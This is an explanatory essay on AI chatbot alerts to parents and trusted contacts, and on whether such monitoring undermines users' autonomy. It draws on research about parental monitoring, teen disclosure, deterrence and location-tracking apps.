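# Protective AI Monitoring and the Autonomy of the People It Watches

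## What protective monitoring is and how it can defeat its purpose

A protective monitor is a system that watches a person's activity for signs of danger, with the stated aim of keeping that person safe. Some monitors are phone apps that scan a child's messages. Others work inside AI chatbots and read what users type. When the software finds something worrying, the company that runs it may tell a parent, a friend or the emergency services. The people being watched often want the protection, but they also want to speak freely and run their own lives. A monitor that limits either freedom too much can leave them less safe than before.

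*Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT's alerts to parents, describes how a teenager's message can trigger an alert. In a hypothetical case, a fifteen-year-old girl who has linked her account to her mother's tells ChatGPT that she has been thinking about hurting herself. Software flags the message, a trained reviewer finds signs of acute distress, and her mother gets an email, a text message and a push notification.

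### The chain from observation to response

Protective monitoring has five steps: observation, flag, review, alert and response. The software observes the monitored person and produces a flag when it detects signs that something may be wrong. Someone reviews the flag, though in some products the software does this instead. The company then sends an alert about the monitored person to a recipient, who responds. A fault at any step can prevent help from arriving.

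Monitoring covers only what a person does on a watched account. A teenager can avoid it by using a different chatbot or giving a false age. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute of the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes test accounts that were registered as adults and never moved to ChatGPT's teen version, even after the testers said they were thirteen. A teenager can also unlink her account from her parent's at any time, according to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The alerts then stop, though the parent learns that she has unlinked it. She can also keep the account linked and avoid saying anything important on it.

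Monitoring systems can raise false alarms about people who are not in the danger flagged, or fail to send an alert about someone who is in danger. Burke, Bettis and colleagues, in *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, studied MMGuardian, a paid app that scans a child's texts, searches and social media. They warn that slang, remarks taken out of context or messages about somebody else can trigger its alerts. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute triggered no alerts when they wrote openly about suicidal thoughts on new parent-linked ChatGPT accounts, a result that OpenAI disputes.

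Human review should catch some of the false alarms, but it takes time, and a reviewer who has never met the girl has little to go on besides the conversation. Review also intrudes on the girl's privacy, even when the reviewer dismisses the flag and her mother hears nothing, because a stranger has looked at something the girl may have thought she was telling only a machine.

The company may decide not to send an alert. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI had banned the account of the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada but had not told the authorities. That case concerned danger to other people, so it falls outside protective monitoring in the strict sense, but a company can also notice danger to a user and tell no one. An alert can also go to the wrong person. ChatGPT allows each teenager one linked parent,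 who may be the parent the teenager is afraid of.

Companies have the least control over how people respond to an alert. Burke and colleagues point out that young people often have a bad experience when a parent learns of their suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and that a hurtful or dismissive reaction may raise the risk and make the child less likely to confide again. The results of their survey were more hopeful. They questioned 217 American parents within two weeks of the parents receiving a suicide-risk alert from MMGuardian. About 32% said they first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk. About 72% thought the alert had brought them closer to the child, and parents commonly responded by telling the child they loved them and talking to find out more.

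These figures deserve some weight because, according to earlier research reviewed in the study, between 35% and 43% of young people with a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts never tell their parents. However, the researchers did not survey the children. They also left out parents who felt no concern on reading the alert, which removes most of the obvious false alarms, and parents who pay for a monitoring app may be more inclined than others to think well of it. The survey shows that alerts can reach parents who did not know, and that many of those parents believe the outcome was good, but it cannot show whether their children confided more or less afterwards.

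Help arrives only if every link works, so modest failure rates compound. If each of the five links worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, help would reach only about 59 of every 100 people who needed it.

### What operates in late 2026

OpenAI's alerts to parents first covered self-harm, and the company has widened them since September 2025. In July 2026 it added alerts for when it closes a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). In August it added alerts about eating disorders when it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the chatbot that it applies automatically when it estimates that a user is under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The alerts still depend on a linked account, because an age estimate does not give OpenAI a parent to contact. Parents cannot read the conversations, and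 OpenAI tells them that the notifications "are not real-time monitoring" and may miss some concerns.

Adults have had a counterpart since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name one other adult whom the company may notify. When the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT first warns the user that the contact may be notified and suggests ways for the user to reach out to that person directly. Reviewers then decide whether to notify the contact, and the company tries to complete the review in under an hour.

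In February 2026, Instagram said it would alert parents when teenagers repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm (Ortutay, *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens repeatedly search for terms*). In July, Meta (2026) extended the alerts to teenagers' conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. These alerts were for parents using Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, with the rest of the world to follow by the end of the year. Staff review every flag, and Meta alerts the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, accepting that some alerts will be unnecessary. By late October, the feature covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, according to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026).

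According to Meta's guide for parents, supervising parents can also see up to ten topics that their teenager raised with the assistant over the past week. They can see this list even when there is no sign of danger. Reading it is ordinary observation with a company's help, so it has to be justified without appealing to an emergency.

Meta is also building a broader system to contact emergency services when a conversation suggests that a user, adult or teenager, is at imminent risk of suicide. The company already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and reports making more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year. These referrals go to a public authority, without necessarily involving anyone the user knows.

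Google has released no equivalent for Gemini, its chatbot. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found text in the code of Google's Android app in November telling a child that a parent will hear of chats "related to hurting yourself", though features found in unreleased code sometimes never launch. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, restricts its consumer product to adults. ABC News noted in *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) that Anthropic looks for signs that a user is under 18 and disables the account. This avoids an alert to the teenager's parents but also ends the conversation.

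### Two senses of autonomy

Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own reasons. For an adult, this is mostly about whether she makes her own decisions now, such as whom to tell about her troubles and what to do about them. A child has some claim to this too, and the claim grows with age. But she is also still learning to govern herself, which includes learning to judge risks, notice when she can't handle a problem alone, and ask for help. People who argue about whether monitoring harms a child's autonomy can easily mean different things by it, either her freedom to make decisions now or her growing ability to make them well.

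The same measure can limit a person's choices now and make her more independent later. ChatGPT has a study mode that gives hints and guiding questions when a pupil might prefer the answer. A parent can switch it on for a linked teenager, who cannot change the setting. A girl who wants to finish her homework and go out loses a choice that evening, but if the mode works as intended, she gets better at working things out for herself.

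A monitor can leave a girl free to do as she likes from day to day and still hinder the growth of her autonomy. If it blocks nothing but calls her mother whenever she gets into difficulty, she may get little practice in recognising trouble or deciding whom to turn to, because the monitor always acts first. Leaving her entirely alone does not guarantee that she will learn these skills either. A crisis that ends in serious injury or death takes away both her present freedom and the adult life she would have had, and severe depression can make it hard for a person of any age to act on her own reasons. An alert that interrupts such a crisis may override what she wants that night and still protect her autonomy over the years that follow.

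### Three claims about the harm

The worry that protective monitoring defeats its purpose usually runs together three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Monitoring may reduce what people disclose.* A chatbot monitor depends on voluntary disclosure, since the software can flag only what the user has typed. Schenck wondered whether Gemini's notice might stop teenagers from sharing their struggles, leaving parents even less informed. The company's records don't show this withheld disclosure, meaning what a person would have said but keeps back because someone may report it.

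This invented example illustrates what it would take for teenagers' silence to defeat the monitor. Suppose that 100 teenagers in danger would confide in a chatbot if nobody were watching, and that the software and reviewers together catch 60% of those who confide. If 30 of the 100 keep quiet because of the monitor, 70 still confide and parents receive 42 alerts, compared with none if there were no monitor. Testers who type alarming messages into the system would measure the 60% detection rate but miss the 30 teenagers who kept quiet.

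Those 30 people lose whatever good confiding would have done them, such as the chatbot directing them to a crisis line. Let *w* be the share of users who keep quiet, *s* the share of confiding users whom the monitor catches, *A* the average good that an alert does and *C* the average good that confiding does. Leaving false alarms aside, the monitor helps on balance when (1 − *w*) × *s* × *A* is greater than *w* × *C*. With 30% silent, an alert needs to do only about 0.7 times as much good as confiding, but with 60% silent it needs to do 2.5 times as much. Whether a chilling effect makes a monitor do more harm than good therefore depends on how large the effect is and on what happens after an alert.

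*Monitoring may weaken people's ability to manage risk themselves.* They may lose practice, as described above, and come to assume that somebody will step in. Monitoring could also strengthen this ability. A frightened teenager whose mother responds well may learn that asking for help is safe, and Trusted Contact's prompts encourage users to reach out themselves before anyone does it for them. The claim that monitoring weakens this ability is harder to test than the one about disclosure, because the skill takes years to develop and parents may watch most closely the children who were already struggling.

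*Monitoring may wrong people even if it does neither of these things.* Suppose a company secretly reads a young woman's conversations for a year, finds no danger, tells nobody and deletes its notes. She never learns of it, so she confides as freely as before and loses no skill. If the company still had no right to read them, it wronged her. One reply is that danger can justify the intrusion. Larry Magid, the head of the online-safety group ConnectSafely, takes roughly this view in a statement that Meta published: teenagers have a right to privacy, but parents need to know if a child may be at risk of self-harm. This reply is strongest when the danger is real. It is weaker for a false alarm, because the company has passed on a confidence without the emergency that would have excused it.

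The claims about disclosure and managing risk are empirical, so studies can support or refute them. The claim about wronging people is moral. It depends partly on facts, such as the person's age and how grave the danger was, but measuring outcomes can't settle it. If a monitor's purpose is safety, only the empirical claims describe a monitor that defeats its purpose, because a monitor could save lives and still wrong some of the people it watches.

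### Parents as a comparison

Chatbot alerts are too new to have been studied extensively, so much of the available evidence comes from families. Parents have always watched over their children for the children's own good, and researchers can question both parents and children and follow a family for years. Burke and colleagues cite a finding that 72% of parents were using digital parental control tools as of 2020. Research on families is also relevant because most of the new chatbot alerts go to a parent.

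A parent who notices that something is wrong usually handles every step alone. A mother might see her daughter's face at breakfast, know that the girl often quotes song lyrics, ask a question, get a poor answer and try again later in the week. A company's monitor divides that work among software, a reviewer and a recipient, and the people who make the early judgements do not know the child. The mother becomes involved late and receives a short notice instead of the conversation. The girl also cannot bargain with the software over how closely it watches her, as she might with her mother.

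Parents and companies also have different motives. A parent ordinarily loves the child. The people who design a company's monitor may care a great deal about its users, but the company must also consider lawsuits and its reputation. OpenAI released parental controls about a month after the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, as Axios reported in *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025). A company in that position has a reason to send alerts that protect it from blame, whether or not they help the child.

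AI monitoring also has to work at a far larger scale than a parent does. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. If only one in a hundred of them had a linked parent or a trusted contact, reviewers would have 12,000 people to assess each week. A parent who misreads a child can also apologise in person.

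It is hard to say which way all this biases the comparison. A teenager might mind a company's software less than a mother who reads her diary, because the software has no relationship with her and will not later bring up what she wrote. Or she might mind the software more, because she might forgive her mother for what she would resent from a stranger. Findings about families are more useful for the last step, where a parent responds to a child, than for the earlier ones. They are least useful for alerts to the police and for monitoring adults, who have outgrown the authority that makes a parent's watching acceptable.

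## Whether being watched makes people behave more safely

For decades, psychologists found that teenagers whose parents knew where they were and who they were with got into less trouble. Most called this knowledge "monitoring" and concluded that parents should watch their children more closely. Dishion, a psychologist writing for the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, called adequate monitoring "a necessary but not sufficient condition for effective parenting" and thought prevention programmes could improve it. The advice also reached the public, and in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, Tilton-Weaver and Marshall recall television advertisements in which parents said they knew their children didn't smoke because they asked.

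The case for protective monitoring rests on similar reasoning. If parents who know more have safer children, software that gives parents more information should make children safer. But this follows only if knowledge is what protects the child, and if knowledge gained by watching works as well as knowledge gained in other ways.

### Where parents' knowledge comes from

Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, noticed that most earlier researchers had used questionnaires that measured how much parents knew about a teenager's friends, whereabouts and free time, not whether they watched the teenager. The researchers treated a high score as a sign of monitoring. But a father who never asks questions and whose daughter chats to him all through dinner would score higher than one who questions his daughter every night and gets one-word answers.

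Stattin and Kerr therefore questioned 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents, and measured three possible sources of the parents' knowledge separately. They measured disclosure with questions such as whether a teenager wants to tell her parents about an evening out when she gets home. They measured solicitation with questions such as how often parents start conversations about the school day. Control meant rules that require a teenager to account for herself, such as needing permission to stay out late on a weeknight.

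The same two researchers published a companion paper that year with a second Swedish sample. *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?* (Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues, 2025) reports that in both samples, disclosure predicted what parents knew more strongly than the parents' own efforts did. According to Kiesner and colleagues (2009), when Stattin and Kerr analysed disclosure, solicitation, control and time spent hanging out together, only disclosure was reliably related to rule-breaking. Researchers in the United States, Chile and the Philippines later found similarly that parents knew when their children told them, and that parents who tried to find out did not always succeed.

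This undermines the advice to watch more closely, because the old correlation could have arisen even if watching did no good. Lahey, Van Hulle and colleagues (2008) tested one possible explanation, that the most delinquent teenagers have the most to hide and so tell their parents the least, which leaves their parents knowing the least. If that fully explained the correlation, a parent who got the missing information from an app would know more about the trouble without having reduced it.

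Teenagers also affect how their parents behave. In a project report for the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, Stattin and Kerr's group complained that almost all earlier studies had assumed that only parents influenced children, and not the reverse. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe a Dutch study that followed families while the children were between thirteen and sixteen and found that parents relaxed their control as their children became more delinquent and told them less. A researcher who studied those families only at the end would have found lax parents with delinquent children, and might well have concluded that the lax parenting caused the delinquency.

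Stattin and Kerr described the disclosure in their study as voluntary, but Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out that only one item asked whether teenagers were willing to tell. A boy who tells his mother about his evening because she would otherwise ground him counts as disclosing, just like a boy who enjoys talking to her. Some of the disclosure that Stattin and Kerr called voluntary may therefore be the result of parental pressure.

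Parents may also influence disclosure in gentler ways. Vieno and colleagues (2009) describe a statistical model by Soenens and colleagues in which parents' monitoring and control were related to how much children disclosed, disclosure was related to how much parents knew, and parents' knowledge was related to less antisocial behaviour. If this model is right, parents matter a good deal, mostly by making it easier or harder for the child to talk.

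Research on families in treatment gives some support for this. *The Influence of Therapist Adherence on Multisystemic Therapy Treatment Outcome for Adolescents* studied Western Australian families who received an intensive therapy for antisocial behaviour in teenagers. The researchers tested whether disclosure, solicitation and control rose more when therapists kept closely to the method. Only disclosure did, and the teenager's behaviour also improved in families where it rose. The study was retrospective, so it can't establish that talking more caused the improvement. Teenagers may have disclosed more because they were behaving better and had less to conceal.

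### Changes within one family

Most of this research compares families with one another, but a parent wants to know what will happen to her own child if she starts asking more questions. The two answers can be opposite, as these invented figures show.

| | Parent's questions per week | Times the child got into trouble that year |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, first year | 2 | 6 |
| Family A, second year | 4 | 8 |
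| Family B, first year | 8 | 1 |
| Family B, second year | 10 | 3 |

Family B asks far more questions than Family A and has far less trouble, so comparing the two makes asking look protective. But within each family, the year with more questions was also the year with more trouble. Perhaps Family B has always been talkative and its child cautious, while in the second year both children made rougher friends and both sets of parents grew worried. In that case, asking questions caused neither pattern.

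Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog (2019), in *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, separated the two comparisons in real data. They surveyed 1,515 Swedish teenagers once a year for three years, starting at about age thirteen, using versions of Stattin and Kerr's scales. They used a statistical model to estimate each family's usual level of disclosure, solicitation, control and delinquency, then tested whether a departure from the usual level on one measure predicted a departure on another the next year.

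The table gives their standardised coefficients from year one to year two and from year two to year three. A coefficient of −0.18 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the predictor goes with a fall of 0.18 standard deviations in the outcome a year later.

| Rise above the family's usual level | Delinquency a year later | Disclosure a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −0.180, −0.155 | 0.219, 0.188 |
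| Solicitation | 0.011, 0.010 (not significant) | 0.173, 0.160 |
| Control | −0.060, −0.064 | 0.008, 0.009 (not significant) |

When the researchers compared families, teenagers whose parents asked more questions were less delinquent (a correlation of −0.173), but this link disappeared when they compared each family with itself over time. Families with stricter parental control did not have significantly less delinquent children than other families, but when parents became stricter than usual, delinquency fell slightly the following year. Teenagers' disclosure to their parents was linked to less delinquency in both comparisons, and its effect within families was between two and three times as large as that of control.

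The right-hand column matters most for the worry that monitoring silences people. Parents who asked more than usual heard more from their children a year later, and children who disclosed more than usual were then asked more. Tighter rules made no detectable difference to disclosure. On average, then, ordinary parental attention did not reduce candour in these families. A rise in delinquency, however, predicted less disclosure the year after.

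These results come entirely from the teenagers' own answers, and only 67% of the teenagers were still taking part in the third year. Serious trouble was also rare, with average delinquency at the start below 1.1 on a scale where 1 meant "never". The method removes the influence of anything about a family that stays the same, such as a child's genes, but a new group of friends or a divorce could still affect both the parents' questions and the child's behaviour.

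Pelham, Tapert and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about monitoring in *Parental Knowledge/Monitoring and Adolescent Substance Use*. They studied 8,780 young Americans and subtracted each person's earlier scores from their later ones, which cancels out anything that stayed the same. Substance use tended to fall when the young person thought parental knowledge and monitoring had risen, and the researchers took this as support for a causal effect. But they combined knowledge and monitoring in a single measure, so a girl who started telling her mother more would score higher even if her mother's behaviour had not changed.

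### Teenagers who respond badly to questions

An average effect of zero can mean that parents' questions do nothing, or that they help in some homes and do harm in others. Kapetanovic and colleagues raise the possibility that families differ too much for one rule to fit them all. Other work on the same group of Swedish teenagers suggests who might be harmed. Olsson, Kalin and colleagues (2025) summarise this work in *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence*. They report that solicitation does not protect against mental health problems or risky behaviour and can be associated with worse outcomes, especially among teenagers with adventurous temperaments or poor relationships with their parents.

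A girl who already distrusts her father may hear "Where were you?" as an accusation. But parents also question a child more when they have reason to worry, and they may have the most reason to worry about a daring child or one who no longer speaks to them.

Some evidence points the other way. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall cite American research by Laird and colleagues in which mothers' questions were associated with falling delinquency among young teenagers who spent a lot of time unsupervised, and among those who doubted that their parents had any right to ask. A designer might have expected the doubters to react worst. No one has yet produced a profile that lets a company reliably predict which teenagers will respond badly to a parent's questions.

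Nor do teenagers always want less attention. Cottrell, Rishel and colleagues (2015), in *Do Parents Meet Adolescents’ Monitoring Standards?*, asked 519 West Virginian teenagers whether their parents should monitor them more, less or about the same, compared with what a "good parent" might do. In every area they asked about, more than 60% chose "about the same". The rest were divided in an interesting way:

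| Area of life | Wanted more monitoring | Wanted less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 25.8% | 8.5% |
| Schoolwork | 24.2% | 12.3% |
| Mood | 15.3% | 19.8% |
| Plans with friends | 12.6% | 22.8% |
| Telephone use | 5.5% | 23.8% |

A chatbot alert about self-harm fits three of these categories. It concerns the teenager's health, where she is most likely to want more attention from her parents. But it also concerns her mood, on which teenagers were split, and it comes from monitoring her device use, which they were least likely to want more of.

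The teenagers who wanted more monitoring overall, about one in ten, told their parents the least and took the most risks. Some may have been neglected and wished somebody would notice. The survey questioned them only once, so it can't show whether parental inattention led to the risk-taking, but it does suggest that not every secretive teenager wants to be left alone.

### How watching might protect without informing anyone

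Aks and colleagues accept that most of what parents know comes from what their children tell them. But they object that many researchers, after finding that parents learn little by watching, lost interest in watching because they assumed it could provide only knowledge. Parents might influence a child by watching even if they learn nothing.

Suppose a mother turns on location sharing on her son's phone and never opens the app. He knows she could look, so he stays away from a house where people are drinking. Or suppose she tries to meet his friends' parents and fails, but he notices that she cares who his friends are. Some theorists think monitoring works by creating a "parental presence" in the child's mind, so that he remembers his parents' expectations when they are elsewhere. Others emphasise that a parent who keeps watch catches and punishes particular offences, even if she knows little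 about the child's life in general. Monitoring might even work by mistake, if a parent sets a rule because of an unfounded suspicion and the rule happens to keep the child out of trouble.

To show that such a route exists, Aks and colleagues looked for studies that had tested whether knowledge explains the link between monitoring and how teenagers fare. They found only three, with 16 tests in total. Monitoring's indirect effect on outcomes through knowledge was statistically significant in seven of the tests. They calculated that knowledge accounted for 6% to 34% of monitoring's total effect, leaving at least 66% to be explained by something else.

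The best of the three studies, by Lippold and colleagues, followed 780 children from rural American schools. The researchers measured monitoring in the autumn of sixth grade, knowledge the following spring and behaviour two years after that. Knowledge accounted for 15% of monitoring's effect on substance use and 34% of its effect on delinquency.

The percentages come from only five of the 16 tests, because the calculation makes no sense when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and because some of the coefficients were never published. One of the five also appears to be wrong. The paper reports 6% for antisocial behaviour, but applying its formula to its printed coefficients gives about 39%. The corrected range would be roughly 8% to 39%, which still leaves most of the effect unexplained.

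A bigger difficulty is the direction of the effects. Four tests found significant direct effects, meaning effects that remain once knowledge is held constant. In two of them, both from a study of American high-school students by Fletcher and colleagues, more monitoring went with *more* substance use. Perhaps parents had begun to watch because they suspected something. Whatever the reason, these two results cannot count as evidence that monitoring protects teenagers in some way other than by informing parents. A direct effect can also come from poor measurement, since a crude questionnaire about knowledge will understate the effect of knowledge. Aks and colleagues are right that nobody has shown that monitoring works only by informing parents, but showing that it works in another way requires evidence about that particular way.

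There is some evidence of deterrence. In *How Does Parental Monitoring Reduce Adolescent Substance Use?*, Pelham, Tapert and colleagues (2024) surveyed 4,503 American teenagers aged 11 to 15. They wanted to know whether monitoring reduces substance use because parents catch and punish it, or because teenagers fear that their parents would find out. They asked about occasions in the past month when the teenagers had turned down a chance to drink or use drugs because of that fear.

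Nearly 4% of the teenagers had used alcohol or drugs in the past month. According to HomeWord's culture blog, the study found that this figure would have been 40% higher without the fear of being caught. The researchers found no evidence that closer monitoring made parents more likely to catch a teenager who did use something. Newswire's press release, *Parents’ Watchful Eye May Keep Young Teens From Trying Alcohol, Drugs*, therefore attributes the lower use to the fear of being caught rather than to punishment.

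HealthDay's *A Parent's Watchful Eye Does Keep Kids From Drugs, Alcohol* (2024) reported a 40% cut in use, which overstates the effect. If 40 teenagers in every 1,000 used a substance and the figure would otherwise have been 40% higher, then 56 would have used one and 16 held back. A fall from 56 to 40 is a cut of about 29%. That would still be worthwhile for something that takes parents so little effort, but the estimate depends on teenagers knowing why they turned down a drink. Some of the 16 might have refused anyway and given their parents as a convenient reason.

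### Adults under surveillance at work

Employers also count on deterrence when they track what their staff do on their computers. Research by the management scholar Chase Thiel and colleagues suggests that this can backfire. In a survey, monitored employees reported breaking more rules than unmonitored ones. Because employers may monitor most closely where rule-breaking is already common, the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave people tasks that offered a chance to cheat, and the half who were told they were being monitored cheated more than the rest.

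Thiel and colleagues' proposed explanation is that monitoring weakens people's sense of agency. Someone who works unobserved has to decide for herself whether to be honest, but under observation she may come to feel that the supervisor is responsible for enforcing the rules and for whatever goes unpunished. She can then cheat more easily without thinking badly of herself. The researchers also found that this loss of agency was smaller among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

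If the same thing happened with protective monitors, a teenager might put off telling anyone how bad she feels because she assumes the software would have alerted someone if things were serious. This is a guess by analogy, and the situations differ in two ways. Cheating on a paid task is a small, deliberate wrong against an employer, whereas a person in danger has her own reasons to want to be safe. A child may also well believe that a parent is monitoring her for her own benefit, which an employee has little reason to believe of an employer.

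### From families to a monitor of conversations

The deterrence evidence concerns acts that a person can decide against. A teenager can refuse a drink because a parent might find out. The same fear cannot make her decide against being suicidal, though it can make her decide against typing about it. Fear of discovery might therefore leave her in the same danger and remove the only sign of it that the software could have detected. A designer can reasonably cite the research on teenage drinking to support a monitor that discourages buying drugs online, but not one that reads conversations for signs of despair.

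Where deterrence is a legitimate aim, it may require less observation than companies assume. The teenagers in the 2024 survey held back because they thought their parents might find out, even though closer monitoring did not seem to make discovery more likely. A clear statement of what a monitor looks for might therefore provide much of the deterrence. Meta goes further by showing supervising parents a weekly list of chat topics, and a company that wants to justify such a list as a deterrent should have to show that it deters more than a plain notice would. The notice must still be true, because a company that announces monitoring it doesn't carry out deceives both the child and the parent who relies on it.

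The Swedish results are more useful once an alert has been sent and a parent has to decide what to say. Parents who asked more questions than usual went on to hear more, which gives some reassurance that asking need not make a child withdraw. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall add that angry reactions to a teenager's confession do not seem to help. An alert that includes advice on how to open the conversation therefore has more evidence behind it than one that only reports a danger. Yet the company usually cannot tell whether the parent and child are on good terms, and Olsson and colleagues' summary suggests that questions may do the most harm when they are not. Anyone who approves a monitor based on results for the average family should find out what it does in unhappy families, where a child may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

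None of the family researchers randomly assigned parents to watch their children more or less closely, so all of their estimates could reflect an unmeasured cause. They mostly studied delinquency, drinking and drugs, and a parent's influence over shoplifting is weak evidence of her influence over suicidal thoughts. Surveys a year apart also miss what happens in the days after a bad conversation. The parents in these studies mostly watched by asking questions and setting rules, which a child can answer, dodge or argue with. The research on apps and location trackers covers monitoring that is closer to what companies now sell.

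Companies could fill part of the gap themselves. Meta introduced its chatbot alerts in four countries before the rest of the world, and a staged launch like that creates a temporary comparison group. Researchers could survey teenagers in both groups of countries before and after the launch, asking whether they had been in serious distress, whom they had told and what they had kept out of the chat. Randomly choosing which families get the feature first would be better still, because countries differ in many other ways. Researchers would have to survey the teenagers outside the product.

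## What monitoring apps and location trackers do to families

When a mother asks her son where he has been, he knows she is asking and decides what to tell her. His answer may be incomplete or untrue, but it usually includes some explanation. If she looks up his phone on a map instead, she gets a more accurate answer without speaking to him. *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances* (Boele, Bülow and Keijsers, 2026) describes how such tracking differs from conversation. It takes little effort, gives precise information and covers the past as well as the present, but it leaves out feelings and reasons, and some tools work without the child's consent or knowledge.

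Stattin and Kerr found that parents learned most from what their teenagers chose to tell them. Tracking gets around that choice, so findings about ordinary family conversation may not carry over to apps. Tracking can also mislead parents. A map can show a father that his daughter is at a party she had promised to avoid, but not that she went there to fetch a drunken friend. Like a conversation, a chatbot alert starts from the girl's own words about how she feels. But she did not address those words to her parents, so the alert, like tracking, gets around her choice about what to tell them.

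Research on these tools seems mixed. The best-known papers on parental control apps, from 2017 and 2018, are mostly critical, but larger and more recent surveys of location tracking have found much less sign of harm to teenagers.

### The early case against monitoring apps

Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation* (2017), examined 75 Android apps for teenagers' online safety and identified 42 kinds of feature. Of the features in these apps, 89% helped parents control their teenagers, and 11% helped teenagers regulate themselves. Fewer than 1% encouraged parents and teenagers to talk about what happened online, and 4% helped teenagers cope with risks they had already encountered. In Spokane Public Radio's *To keep teens safe online they need to learn to manage risk* (2017), Wisniewski said that developers assumed their users were parents, not teenagers.

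The count describes the features developers offered nearly a decade ago. It can't show how the apps affected families, because the researchers didn't study families. *Protection or Punishment?* (Wang, 2021) analysed 58 leading Android apps and found that they varied in how fine-grained their controls were, how much feedback they gave and how far they supported communication between parent and child. A result for one app may therefore not hold for another.

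Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, in *Safety vs. Surveillance* (2018), searched 29,272 Google Play reviews and found 736 by children. These covered 37 apps, and nearly all were written between 2014 and 2016. Of these, 76% gave the app one star. The children's ratings averaged 1.8 stars, while the remaining reviews, presumably by parents, averaged 3.7. One child whose father had installed an app wrote that "he and I have grown farther apart".

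Children complained more often about restrictions than about surveillance, though. Among the 581 reviews with one or two stars, 35% objected to restrictions such as time limits and blocked websites, while 23% objected to the loss of privacy. That is about 134 privacy complaints in the full set of 736 reviews. One screen-time app attracted 29% of all the reviews. The reviews are therefore better evidence that children hate having their phones blocked than that they hate being observed. Some children liked the apps, including one who had found ways around a pornography block but didn't use them, to keep the parents' trust.

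Much the same team (Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues) surveyed 215 American parents of teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *A Matter of Control or Safety?* (2018). Of these parents, 54% had used technology to monitor their teenager's phone, even if only rarely. The researchers then looked for characteristics that predicted which parents did so.

Parents who gave their teenagers little say over their own lives were the most likely to monitor them. Parents rated themselves on a five-point scale of "autonomy granting", and with each extra point the odds of monitoring fell by about 68%. One extra point would take a 54% chance of monitoring down to about 27%. Teenagers who reported more trouble online, such as harassment or sexual solicitation, were more likely to have parents who monitored. The odds doubled with each extra point on the scale of online victimisation, which would take a 54% chance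 to about 70%. Problems with other teenagers raised the odds by a similar amount.

The paper's abstract sums this up as more parental control being associated with more online risks. The researchers treated monitoring as the outcome, so their models predict which families use apps and can't estimate what the apps do to those families. The finding therefore doesn't show that the apps fail or cause harm, though readers can easily take it that way. A further analysis complicates the abstract's summary, because teenagers whose parents supervised them more strictly reported less online victimisation, while those whose parents were more reluctant to let them decide things for themselves reported more.

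### Location tracking in ordinary families

*Digital location tracking* (Burnell, Andrade and colleagues, 2023) studied 729 American adolescents with an average age of 15. About half of the parents and about half of the adolescents reported location tracking. Tracked teenagers drank more and had more externalising problems, such as aggression and rule-breaking, but these links were not consistent across different people's answers or different analyses. Signs of problems among older teenagers and those who reported less positive parenting disappeared after statistical correction. The study is weak evidence of harm, but it does not prove that tracking is harmless.

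*Prevalence and Correlates of Digital Location Tracking Among Parents of Teenagers*, a larger American study of 2,736 families with teenagers aged 14 to 17, suggests a more complicated pattern. The families took part between July 2023 and February 2024. In 76% of them the parents had tracking switched on, and 34% checked it daily. Parents who checked about once a week had the most favourable family lives. Those who rarely or never used tracking and those who checked every day had less warmth and more conflict at home. Teenagers whose parents checked several times a day had markedly more externalising problems.

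If both extremes do worse than the middle, an analysis that looks for a straight-line relationship can find nothing, because the two ends cancel out. This is a reason for caution about the Dutch survey by Boele and colleagues, which looked for straight-line relationships.

That survey is still the most informative study of tracking. In October 2024, the researchers surveyed 525 parent-adolescent pairs, with adolescents aged 11 to 18. Almost every parent (99.6%) tracked their child's school record, bank account or location.

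| What parents tracked | Ever | Several times a week or more |
|---|---|---|
| School record | 96.4% | 48.0% |
| Bank account | 90.1% | 13.1% |
| Location | 65.7% | 29.1% |

Most of the teenagers accepted this monitoring. Location tracking was the least popular kind, and about a quarter called it "not okay". But 28.2% found all three kinds entirely acceptable, and only 0.8% rejected all three.

Before analysing their data, the researchers predicted that teenagers whose parents tracked them more often would feel less free and be more depressed and anxious. They found no support for any of these predictions. They measured lost freedom as "autonomy frustration", using statements such as "Most of the things I do feel like 'I have to'". The standardised coefficients between tracking and autonomy frustration were 0.06 for school and −0.05 for both location and finances, where zero means no relationship.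 More anxious teenagers had their finances tracked slightly less, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, sex and education.

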